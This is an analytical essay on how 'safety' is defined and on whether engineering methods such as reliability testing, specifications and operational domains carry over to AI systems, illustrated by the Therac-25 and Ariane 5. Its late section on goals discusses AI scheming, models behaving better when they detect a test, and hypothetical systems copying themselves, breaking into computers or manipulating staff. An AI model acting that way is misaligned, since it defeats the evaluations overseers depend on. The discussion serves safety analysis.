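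Hollnagel bases this on the theory that work happens in basically the same way whether it turns out well or badly. People constantly adjust what they do to the circumstances, and these adjustments usually succeed. An operator who clears jammed brackets from a press every day without injury has presumably learned something about how to do it, but an investigator who comes only after an accident will see the one attempt that failed. Hollnagel therefore wants managers to see workers as a source of flexibility, and says that managers who follow Safety-I see them mainly as a liability.

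Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects both Hollnagel's account of current safety practice and his proposed remedy. She calls Safety-I a straw man, and writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that works the way Hollnagel describes. She says engineers in aviation, defence and other fields have long tried to design hazards out before anybody gets hurt, instead of waiting for accidents.

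Her better argument is about what "go right" means. If it includes everything people want from a system, more things going right need not mean fewer accidents. A factory can raise its output while giving its workers repetitive strain injuries, and a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the land around it. If "go right" only means that no accident happens, Safety-II restates the old definition. Luck is also a problem for Hollnagel, because the operator of an unguarded press may clear jams for ten years without injury, and a researcher who studied only those successes could mistake a dangerous habit for a skill.

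Leveson is less convincing when she claims that Safety-I does not exist. She concedes that workplace safety comes closest to it. In summarising current engineering, she also writes that investigators explain accidents as linear chains of failures and look for a root cause, which is close to what Hollnagel criticises. She is also promoting a rival approach, Safety-III, which treats accidents as failures to control hazards across a whole organisation.

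It is also unclear how much Hollnagel wants to change. Leveson quotes a 2018 book in which he says efforts to stop things going wrong should be replaced, but complains that his 2014 book ends by recommending that engineers also continue their existing work. Studying ordinary work is a sensible addition to looking for hazards and could reveal shortcuts that no manual mentions, but "things going right" is too vague to use as a definition of safety.

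### Freedom from losses

Leveson defined safety in 1995 as "freedom from accidents or losses", where an accident is an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Ladkin, a system safety specialist, pointed out in 1998 that somebody has to decide which losses count and how large they must be. In her 2020 paper, Leveson leaves this decision to the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. They might count deaths, injuries, pollution and damaged equipment as losses, and in some fields a failed mission.

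Leveson prefers to define safety as an ideal, with no tolerable number of accidents, and then measure how close a system comes to it. She asks whether people would call their bank accounts secure if there were only two break-ins a month. Under this definition, engineers would not tell the public that something is safe when they expect it to kill a few people, but hardly any working machine would count as safe.

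In one place Leveson writes of freedom from "unacceptable losses", so stakeholders still have to judge what they can accept. Unlike under the ISO/IEC definition, they judge kinds of loss, such as a death or a dent, rather than how probable a loss is.

Leveson also moves between two easily confused ideas of safety, freedom from losses and freedom from the conditions that can cause them. An unguarded press that has never hurt anyone meets the first but not the second. Leveson answers that such a press has operated safely so far and that predictions are a matter of risk, but a buyer wants to know whether the press will hurt someone in the future.

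Even the word "hazard" is hard to define. Under Leveson's 1995 definition, a system state is a hazard if, in the worst surroundings, it will inevitably lead to an accident. Ladkin tested this definition on an imaginary machine with two parts. Each part, and the surroundings, can be at setting 1, 2 or 3, and at each step one of the three, chosen at random, moves up by one. A loss occurs if the first part is at 1, the second at 2 and the surroundings at 3.

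Ladkin's machine starts with both parts at 1. If the surroundings are already at 3, the two parts are equally likely to move next. The loss occurs if the second part moves, but is prevented for good if the first does. Because the loss is not inevitable, the starting state is not a hazard under the definition, even though the machine can go straight from it to an accident. In 2020 Leveson described hazards as states that "can lead to" losses. That wording counts the starting state as a hazard, but it also means the machine is in a hazardous state as soon as it starts.

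### Three separate disputes

These definitions differ over what to count, how to treat ignorance, and who decides what is acceptable. People can agree on any one of these and still disagree on the others.

Safety experts disagree about which harms to count, even for a bridge. If it collapses, people hold its designers responsible. But people also climb its arches, dive from it, throw things at passing ships, commit crimes in its dark corners and jump from it to kill themselves. Hansson notes that most of these have not traditionally been the designer's responsibility. Designers can often prevent harms that are hard to prevent later, which is a reason to count more of them, but no designer can foresee everything people will do. Safety can also cover losses other than injuries. A probe that misses Mars hurts nobody, but it is an accident if the stakeholders count the failed mission as a loss.

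How people treat ignorance depends partly on the stakes. Hansson's example is a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he will reasonably say no. Expert estimates of risk are also sometimes wrong, and for non-experts the chance of such a mistake may be the largest part of the risk. A person who distrusts a very low official risk estimate therefore isn't necessarily irrational or bad at arithmetic.

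Better knowledge would narrow that dispute, but it would not settle who should decide what risk is acceptable. *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) describes two ways to set an acceptable level of risk. Authorities can infer it from the risks that exposed people already seem to tolerate, or they can choose it in advance, as they do for aviation, railways and workplaces. Road safety has traditionally relied on the first approach, on the view that drivers choose their risks. The chapter argues that road users are mostly passive victims of the safety measures others provide, which makes their apparent acceptance a poor guide.

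Leveson similarly points out that, under the British rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, the owner who profits from a machine and the worker it might injure may disagree about what is reasonable. She borrows a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who in 1972 called such questions "trans-scientific", meaning that people can state them in scientific terms but cannot answer them with science.

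## What changed when software took control of machines?

Experts disagreed about what "safe" meant, but they could agree on how often a valve sticks. When computers began to control machines, engineers no longer had such a figure for the most important part, the software. They had relied on measured failure rates, duplicate parts and spare strength, and none of these works the same way for a program.

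### Failures without wear

Suppose the maker of a workshop press replaces its relays with a computer, whose program is meant to let the slide fall only if the guard is shut and the operator's foot is on the pedal. Relays wear out and fail at random, but the program can fail only systematically. Any mistake in it has been there since the programmer made it, and will make the slide fall at the wrong time whenever the triggering conditions occur.

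Systematic failures can still look random from outside, because the triggering conditions turn up irregularly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but point out that it receives a varying stream of inputs. If a proportion *p* of inputs triggers a mistake and the program handles *n* inputs a year, then:

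*chance of at least one failure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the press's computer reads its sensors ten times a second for 1,000 working hours a year, the number of inputs, *n*, is 36 million. If one input in a billion triggers a mistake, the chance of a failure that year is about 3.5%. Software can therefore have a failure rate, but the rate depends on both the program and how people use it. The same program may have a very different rate in a workshop where operators work faster.

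Duplication also helps less with software than with valves. A second computer running the same program protects against a burnt-out chip but not against an error in the program, because both copies receive the same inputs and produce the same wrong output at the same moment.

Engineers therefore tried having separate teams write versions of the same program, then taking a vote between the outputs. In the best-known test, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If failures were independent, two such versions would both fail on about one input in two million, but joint failures were far more common than independence implies.

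According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, separately written versions of a program fail together partly because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and programmers working independently make mistakes on the same ones. They add that separate versions do improve reliability, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

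Software has no real equivalent of spare strength. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold twenty, so one test with a heavy load covers all the lighter ones, but a program may handle 32,767 correctly and fail at 32,768. Littlewood and Strigini note that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers cannot guard against failure by doubling a safety margin. They also doubt that building the same functions in hardware would help, because equally complex circuits could contain the same design mistakes.

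### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the machine to treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger hits a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evens them out. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam. The main hazard is the strong beam coming on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

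Manufacturers had traditionally handled this hazard with interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from starting. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had them, along with independent protective circuits. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these protections with software checks. This is much like a press maker removing the fixed guard and relying on a program to hold the slide up.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. Leveson (1995) reports in *Medical Devices* that AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. The estimate apparently covered only hardware faults, so even if it was correct, it left out the program that now had to keep patients safe.

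AECL had also reused code from its earlier machines, including at least one bug. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class started, then stopped blowing for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the same bug. On the Therac-20 it was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the years of use without injury were evidence that the circuits were safe, but not that the code was.

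The bug injured a patient in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and, being experienced, changed it to "e" for electron within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the part of the program that set the beam did not register changes. Another part did, and it moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient therefore received the strong beam with no target in its path, and he died five months later. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000.

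Three weeks later, the same operator treated another Tyler patient, who died because of the same fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce it. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager explained that they had to edit the settings quickly. If they had typed more slowly, they could have tested the machine for years without finding the fault. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that their manager later told users the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but said under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

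By the time of the Tyler accidents, AECL had already dismissed several warnings:

- In June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible, and AECL told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected could not occur.
- After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL could not reproduce the problem. It blamed a switch, modified the machine, and claimed an improvement in safety of at least five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times.
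- When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn in January 1986, AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement.

Frequent stops normally make a machine unreliable but still safe. Here they made matters worse, because so many false alarms had taught operators to ignore a real one. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. In Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading that was far too low. As usual, the operator pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam at the patient again.

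Leveson nevertheless calls the software "highly reliable", because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. In her view, AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

The sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different bug. The program used a counter that could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. Whenever the counter was at zero, the program skipped the check on the turntable. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments. The patient, who was due to receive 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and he died in April.

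Fixing the Tyler bug would not have removed this one, and nobody knew how many others remained. The American regulator concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL then added two safeguards that protect patients even from undiscovered bugs: an independent check of the turntable's position and a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse.

### A billion hours without a failure

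Testing cannot rule out such bugs when the permitted failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This target is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the requirement explicitly excludes software faults.

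To see what testing could show, Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. For this observer:

*chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Testers would have to run it without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before they could give it even a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

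Butler and Finelli set a stricter limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, about 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. This is the same difficulty as proving a driverless car safe by test-driving it, but with a far lower permitted failure rate.

Testers can also repair each bug as they find it and predict how reliable the repaired program will be, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the returns diminish quickly. In tests of one military-style command and control system, raising the average time between failures about 3.7-fold took nearly twelve times as much testing. Testing finds the common bugs first, so the rare ones that remain take much longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years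 of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so testers must run the program longer without failure to be confident that it did not.

### Rules for the process

Standards for critical software therefore mostly require a rigorous development process. For example, RTCA's aviation standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace requirements through to code and tests. For the most critical software, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the press, that would include one test in which only the open guard keeps the slide up and another in which only the released pedal does.

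According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronic systems. But it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A good development process does not prove that the resulting software is reliable. If a method has achieved the required reliability in all *n* projects that used it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the next project at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. In practice the evidence is weaker, because developers can seldom show that their earlier programs were that reliable.

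The process can still be useful, because a reviewer may spot in an afternoon a mistake that tests would take centuries to trigger. The danger, as Leveson and Turner warned, is that a company does only what the standard requires. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, connects this to the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. He argues that when engineers can measure a program's reliability, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

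Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers express the other risks in numbers. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that engineers should stop inventing probabilities for software and design for the worst case. She says in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, a risk assessment had convinced managers that the accident could not happen. That is a serious warning, but accidents alone cannot show how often such assessments are right.

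Leveson takes SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a model because it accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began, but had since gone 54 years without losing a SUBSAFE submarine. However, SUBSAFE is mainly meant to keep water out of the hull and bring a flooded submarine back to the surface, so its record is weak evidence that the same approach would work for software.

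### Correct software, lost rocket

A program that met its specification could still cause an accident. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, for instance when the people specifying a program overlook a situation it will face.

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed. The software stored a value related to horizontal speed in a format that went no higher than 32,767. Engineers had left out a check for larger values because the way Ariane 4 flew kept the value below that limit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the value exceeded the limit.

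The specification required a guidance computer to shut down after an error of this kind so that an identical backup could take over, which makes sense for a random hardware fault. But the backup was running the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The calculation that caused the shutdowns served no purpose after lift-off. The rocket's main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The inquiry board blamed errors in specification and design.

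Leveson concludes from accidents like this that safety is an emergent property of the whole system, so examining the parts separately cannot establish it. The same guidance software that was safe on one rocket destroyed another. The Therac-25 overdoses likewise had several causes besides a bug, including missing interlocks, a fast typist and a manufacturer that did not believe its customers.

The guidance computers in the Ariane 5 accident did what their specification required, so whether any component failed depends on whether a bad specification counts as a failure. More tests against the same specification would not have revealed the problem. The engineers needed to test the software with Ariane 5's planned flight path.

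### Harm stayed physical

Throughout this period, engineers called software safety-related because it controlled something that could cause physical harm. The Therac-25 injured people with radiation, and the Ariane software destroyed a rocket and its satellites. Harm still meant injury or physical damage, even though engineers could no longer measure software's failure rates as they had for valves.

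They could also still trace how a line of code affected a patient's body through a turntable and a beam, and they could block that path with a circuit that cut the beam. The machine had a stated use, and hospitals knew which patients they had exposed to it.

Littlewood and Strigini list banking alongside aircraft among the uses where a computer failure can have very serious consequences, but they discuss both under the broader heading of "dependability". If a payroll program had contained the Yakima bug and skipped every 256th employee, engineers would have called it unreliable but not unsafe.

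## Where does the comparison with engineered machines break down for AI?

After the Ariane 5 accident, the inquiry board could compare the software with its specification and see that the specification was wrong. Developers of machine-learned systems often have no comparable specification. They show a network many examples rather than writing a rule for each case, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough.

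How well the engineering method works for this depends on the system. A network that reads road signs for a car has one task, and the car also has brakes. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about anything from tax returns to chest pain, and its developer may know little about who is asking or why.

### Writing down what it should do

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specifications that developers work from. A car maker may want its network to read signs in all weather, but that goal doesn't specify how thick the fog may be or how much of a sign snow may cover. Nobody can write out every combination of pixels that could show a speed limit sign, so the training photographs serve as a specification. If few of them show fog, the network may never learn to read signs in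 it.

Engineers can still estimate the risk, because they know which mistakes matter. Habli's example of a hazard is a network misclassifying a "slow down" sign in fog. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car passes 50 such signs in fog each year, the network misreads one in 100, and one misreading in 1,000 ends in a crash:

*50 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0005 crashes a year per car*

For a fleet of 10,000 cars, the maker should then expect five such crashes a year and can ask whether that is tolerable. Habli considers this kind of analysis feasible, though challenging, for AI with one narrow task.

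The calculation is much harder for a chatbot. If someone asks how many painkillers they can take, the right answer depends on their age, their other medicines and perhaps their state of mind. The developer can write general rules of conduct, but no document defines a correct answer to every question. According to Habli, developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying its purpose or context. A hospital can specify how it will use a chatbot, but it often has no access to the model or the training data, so it cannot accurately estimate how likely a harmful answer is.

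### Saying where it works

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes giving other AI systems the kind of operational design domain that driverless cars have. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not a "generic" vehicle for every possible use. In her view, the risks of general-purpose models have become intractable because, without a stated domain, there are too many applications to assess.

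Khlaaf would describe a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or the user interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Developers would then assess the risk of each intended use separately. Assessing a chatbot this way would take a lot of work, because Khlaaf's starting list has 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language, which alone give 323 combinations.

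A stated domain also helps only if somebody can keep the system inside it. A car maker can program the car to stop relying on its sign reader in heavy snow. A bank can restrict its chatbot to questions about accounts, although some other questions will get through. A developer who sells the same model to everyone has much less control. The developer can state limits in the terms of use, but these resemble warning labels, which ISO/IEC rank below design and guards as ways to reduce risk.

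Even with a narrow domain, engineers need to know how often things go wrong. In an illustrative assessment of a language model that produces biased text, Khlaaf puts the likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten, a hundredfold range, and leaves better methods of estimating it to future research.

### Seeing how it works

Once investigators found the Therac-25's faulty counter, they could explain why the machine had skipped a safety check. A neural network's mistakes are harder to trace. Habli notes that stickers on a stop sign can fool an image classifier, and there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and correct.

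Khlaaf says that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. So a reviewer can approve every line of the training program and still not know what the sign reader will do. Khlaaf wants developers to also check where the data came from, and to keep using ordinary software methods on the code around the model, where a conventional numerical error has caused uncontrolled acceleration.

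A network can even get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) cites a programmer who used simulated evolution to produce image classifiers. After about an hour, the classifiers scored suspiciously well. The test images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the programs were classifying each image by how long it took to arrive. No score on that test could have revealed this, because the trick worked every time.

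Engineers can partly make up for this by adding protection outside the network. A car can check the sign reader against a map of speed limits and use radar to brake for obstacles, neither of which requires anyone to understand the network. But a chatbot's answer may go straight to a person who has no independent way to check it.

### Keeping the design fixed

An engineer who approves a press expects the factory to keep building the same press. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, asks developers to keep similar control over AI systems by tracking versions of the data, learning algorithms and third-party code, as well as the hardware and software, so that they can trace the effects of a change.

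The maker of the sign reader can do this by freezing the network and retesting every release. It needs to retest widely because the network uses the same internal numbers in every kind of weather, so training it on more photographs of fog could change how it reads signs in sunshine.

A chatbot's developer may replace the model but keep the product's name. A hospital that tested the old model then has evidence about a system it no longer uses, even though the hospital changed nothing. The chatbot's behaviour also depends on the instructions, documents and tools that each customer connects to it. But machine learning doesn't require developers to change a model after approval. They could keep old versions available and announce changes, so the comparison breaks down here mainly because of how companies choose to sell the technology.

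### When the machine has goals

Engineers can assume that a part will behave in use as it did in a test under the same conditions. A valve, for example, is just as likely to stick whether or not an inspector is watching. Korzekwa argues that this assumption fails for advanced AI, because a system whose goals conflict with people's interests has an incentive to avoid behaviour that would reveal those goals.

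Something similar can happen without any intention to deceive. In one of Korzekwa's examples, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he measured how fast the mutant reproduced in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while and then rose again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and Ofria's test had selected for organisms that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs.

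The problem is more serious for models that plan and carry out tasks than for a sign reader, which only outputs the name of a sign and so has little opportunity to pursue a goal. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A training technique reportedly reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but if a model behaves better when it detects a test, the second figure understates how often it will scheme in ordinary use.

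Korzekwa uses this problem to criticise what he calls the product safety model, in which a company builds a system, tests it, and releases it if it passes. This works for a car, because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on a public road. With advanced AI, Korzekwa argues, passing the test may mean little, and the harm could start before release. A system under development might copy itself over the internet, break into other computers or manipulate the staff. The model prevents harm by withholding influence from a system until somebody has verified it, but Korzekwa worries that the system will seek influence it hasn't been given.

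Korzekwa's second point counts against checking only finished products, but not against safety engineering in general. Rocket makers keep people away from test stands, and ISO/IEC want engineers to look for hazards at every stage of a product's life. AI developers could also assess the hazards of training and testing a model before they begin. Korzekwa acknowledges that rules modelled on product safety could be useful in combination with others. Unreliable testing is the harder problem, because an AI model, unlike a rocket, might perform better during a test in order to be approved for use.

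### Is alignment part of safety?

Many AI researchers see AI safety as centred on alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Khlaaf calls this view a confusion. She considers alignment a system requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what stakeholders want a system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, including when it does exactly what its makers wanted.

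Khlaaf illustrates the difference between system requirements and safety requirements with a driverless car. A system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the right lane but makes other drivers brake hard meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement. She objects that developers who equate safety with the system doing what they intended can avoid asking who else might get hurt.

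The usual reply is that a wrong goal is itself the main hazard for a system that pursues goals. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, also count a wrongly specified goal as a hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why. An American healthcare model helped decide which high-risk patients would get extra care. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

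Khlaaf could use this case to argue that somebody should have assessed the harm separately, because the model met its specification and still caused harm. Her opponents could argue that no part of the model was faulty, and that the harm came entirely from giving it the wrong goal.

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a wrong goal counts as a hazard if the system can act on it. Correcting the goal removes the hazard at its source, which is the kind of measure ISO/IEC prefer. Khlaaf therefore goes too far when she says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. She is right that alignment alone does not make a system safe, because a system with good goals can still misread a sign or harm somebody its designers never considered.

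Greater capability also affects the two kinds of hazard differently. It usually makes a sign reader safer by reducing its mistakes, but a system with the wrong goal may do more damage because it is better at achieving that goal.

### Can a system without limits be called safe?

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, Manheim (2023) argues that people who call a language model safe often have not said what would make it unsafe. He compares the model with a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, and can test whether it stays within those limits. The same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. A language model has no such limits, so a tester has nothing definite to check it against. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what people can safely use it for, checked it against a relevant standard,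 and told them not to use it for anything else.

Readers of the post objected that a rod in a car is just as strong with or without a written standard, though one agreed that using it without a standard would be foolish. Another pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though there is no safety standard for bears. A third argued that testers can recognise some dangers without a complete definition, so if they try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is at least some evidence that the model is safe.

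Manheim accepted that a thing may be safe without anyone knowing it, and narrowed his claim to say that people cannot reasonably call a system safe in some respect if they cannot say what being unsafe in that respect would mean. The narrower claim is sound, but it does not support his original conclusion, because without a standard we do not know whether a model is safe. As in the example of the bridge with the hidden crack, the two sides were using "safe" differently. His critics meant the system's actual condition, like the strength of the rod, and Manheim meant what an engineer can justifiably say about it.

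One reader thought the real difficulty was that a language system could cause every type of harm, while a building only has to avoid collapsing. Manheim replied that building safety covers far more than collapse, from radon to the size of fire exits. A chatbot developer could likewise start with a few named harms, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Just calling the chatbot "safe" would still claim too much, but if a claim about dangerous doses were false, a tester could show it.

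### Looking at the whole system

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for traditional safety methods, because disasters come from interactions between machines, people, organisations and incentives, and AI involves all of these too. They use "AI system" to mean everything from the training data to the company's approval process and the pressures on its staff.

Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner needed little further scrutiny because it had worked on a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Approving a medical chatbot because it worked well in customer service is a similar mistake. Kroll and colleagues also discuss Silicon Valley Bank, whose stress test had shown that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions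 in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss.

A company can follow many of their recommendations without understanding how a network works internally. It can protect employees who report bad news, keep track of who approved what, and appoint people to look for ways a product could fail. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official critic achieves little without independence, information and influence over decisions.

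This argument is a good defence of safety engineering as a way of organising work, but it does not supply the missing measurements. A chatbot company could adopt every recommendation and still not know whether a dangerous answer occurs once in a thousand conversations or once in a million. The choice of cases is also a weakness, because a study of disasters cannot show how many organisations with the same faults never had one.

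Kroll and colleagues also dismiss concern about hypothetical future AI because, they argue, risk arises within specific, real systems. But engineers normally look for hazards in a design before anyone builds it. Kroll and colleagues' own approach therefore gives them reason to ask for a detailed account of how the harm would happen, but no reason to ignore Korzekwa's concerns.

### Is safety ever a property of the model?

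Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) makes a related argument about language models. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline at work. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer could ensure that a model never writes phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

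They limit the claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material. They originally also excepted nonconsensual intimate images, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its surroundings. This is sensible advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that work on models is not useless, but it doesn't show that safety is a property of the model. Thicker walls may be a sensible measure for a gas tank, but whether the tank is safe also depends on its valve and on how close people live to it.

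A better argument for O'Keefe's title is that some models cannot do certain kinds of harm in any surroundings. The sign reader can only output names of signs, so nobody can use it to get instructions for making a poison. A model's own tendencies also matter more when it chooses and carries out actions, because the rest of the system has fewer chances to correct it. For most other hazards, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety depends on where the model is used, since the same sign reader is harmless in a museum display but could cause a fatal crash if installed in a car.

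### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Developers nevertheless often report a model's safety as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Kroll and colleagues accept that such tests are useful but object to treating the results as proof of safety. There is also growing evidence that many benchmarks don't even measure the narrower quality they are named after.

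In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 experts. They found problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures that cites the review. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether one model outscored another by chance.

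Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They reasoned that two benchmarks for the same quality should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model, so they could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

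Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad, because they might define the same word in different but reasonable ways, as Desai and colleagues point out. In that case, a buyer who sees only the word "bias" or "refusal" doesn't know which definition the score reflects.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public ranking that combines five benchmarks into one number. Four of the benchmarks could plausibly measure how readily a model refuses dangerous or prohibited requests. On three of these, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so the results could hardly distinguish one model from another. Only the HarmBench scores, which averaged 67%, varied enough for a detailed analysis.

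If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, one number per model should be enough to predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this on 81 models and 398 items by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them with either one number per model or three, one for each kind of request in the benchmark. The best one-number version gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%, and the three-number version about 77% (both converted from the study's measure of error). The gain was modest but much larger than the variation between repeated trials.

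An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two models each have one complete weakness:

| | Direct harmful requests (199) | Requests within a longer scenario (99) | Requests for copyrighted text (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | refuses all | refuses all | refuses none | 298 of 398 (75%) |
| Model B | refuses all | refuses none | refuses all | 299 of 398 (75%) |

Model A will copy out a novel for anyone who asks, and Model B will help with something dangerous if the user presents the request as part of a story. Their scores are almost the same, but few people would consider them equally safe.

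Stewart and colleagues limit their findings to the models they examined, and the three easy benchmarks may still be useful for weaker models. But ISO/IEC's advice to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" also applies to benchmark scores. A score for "refusing direct requests for weapon instructions" would be more informative than a "safety score". It would still measure how often a model refuses, which isn't enough on its own to determine how many people the model will harm.

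### Adapting the old methods

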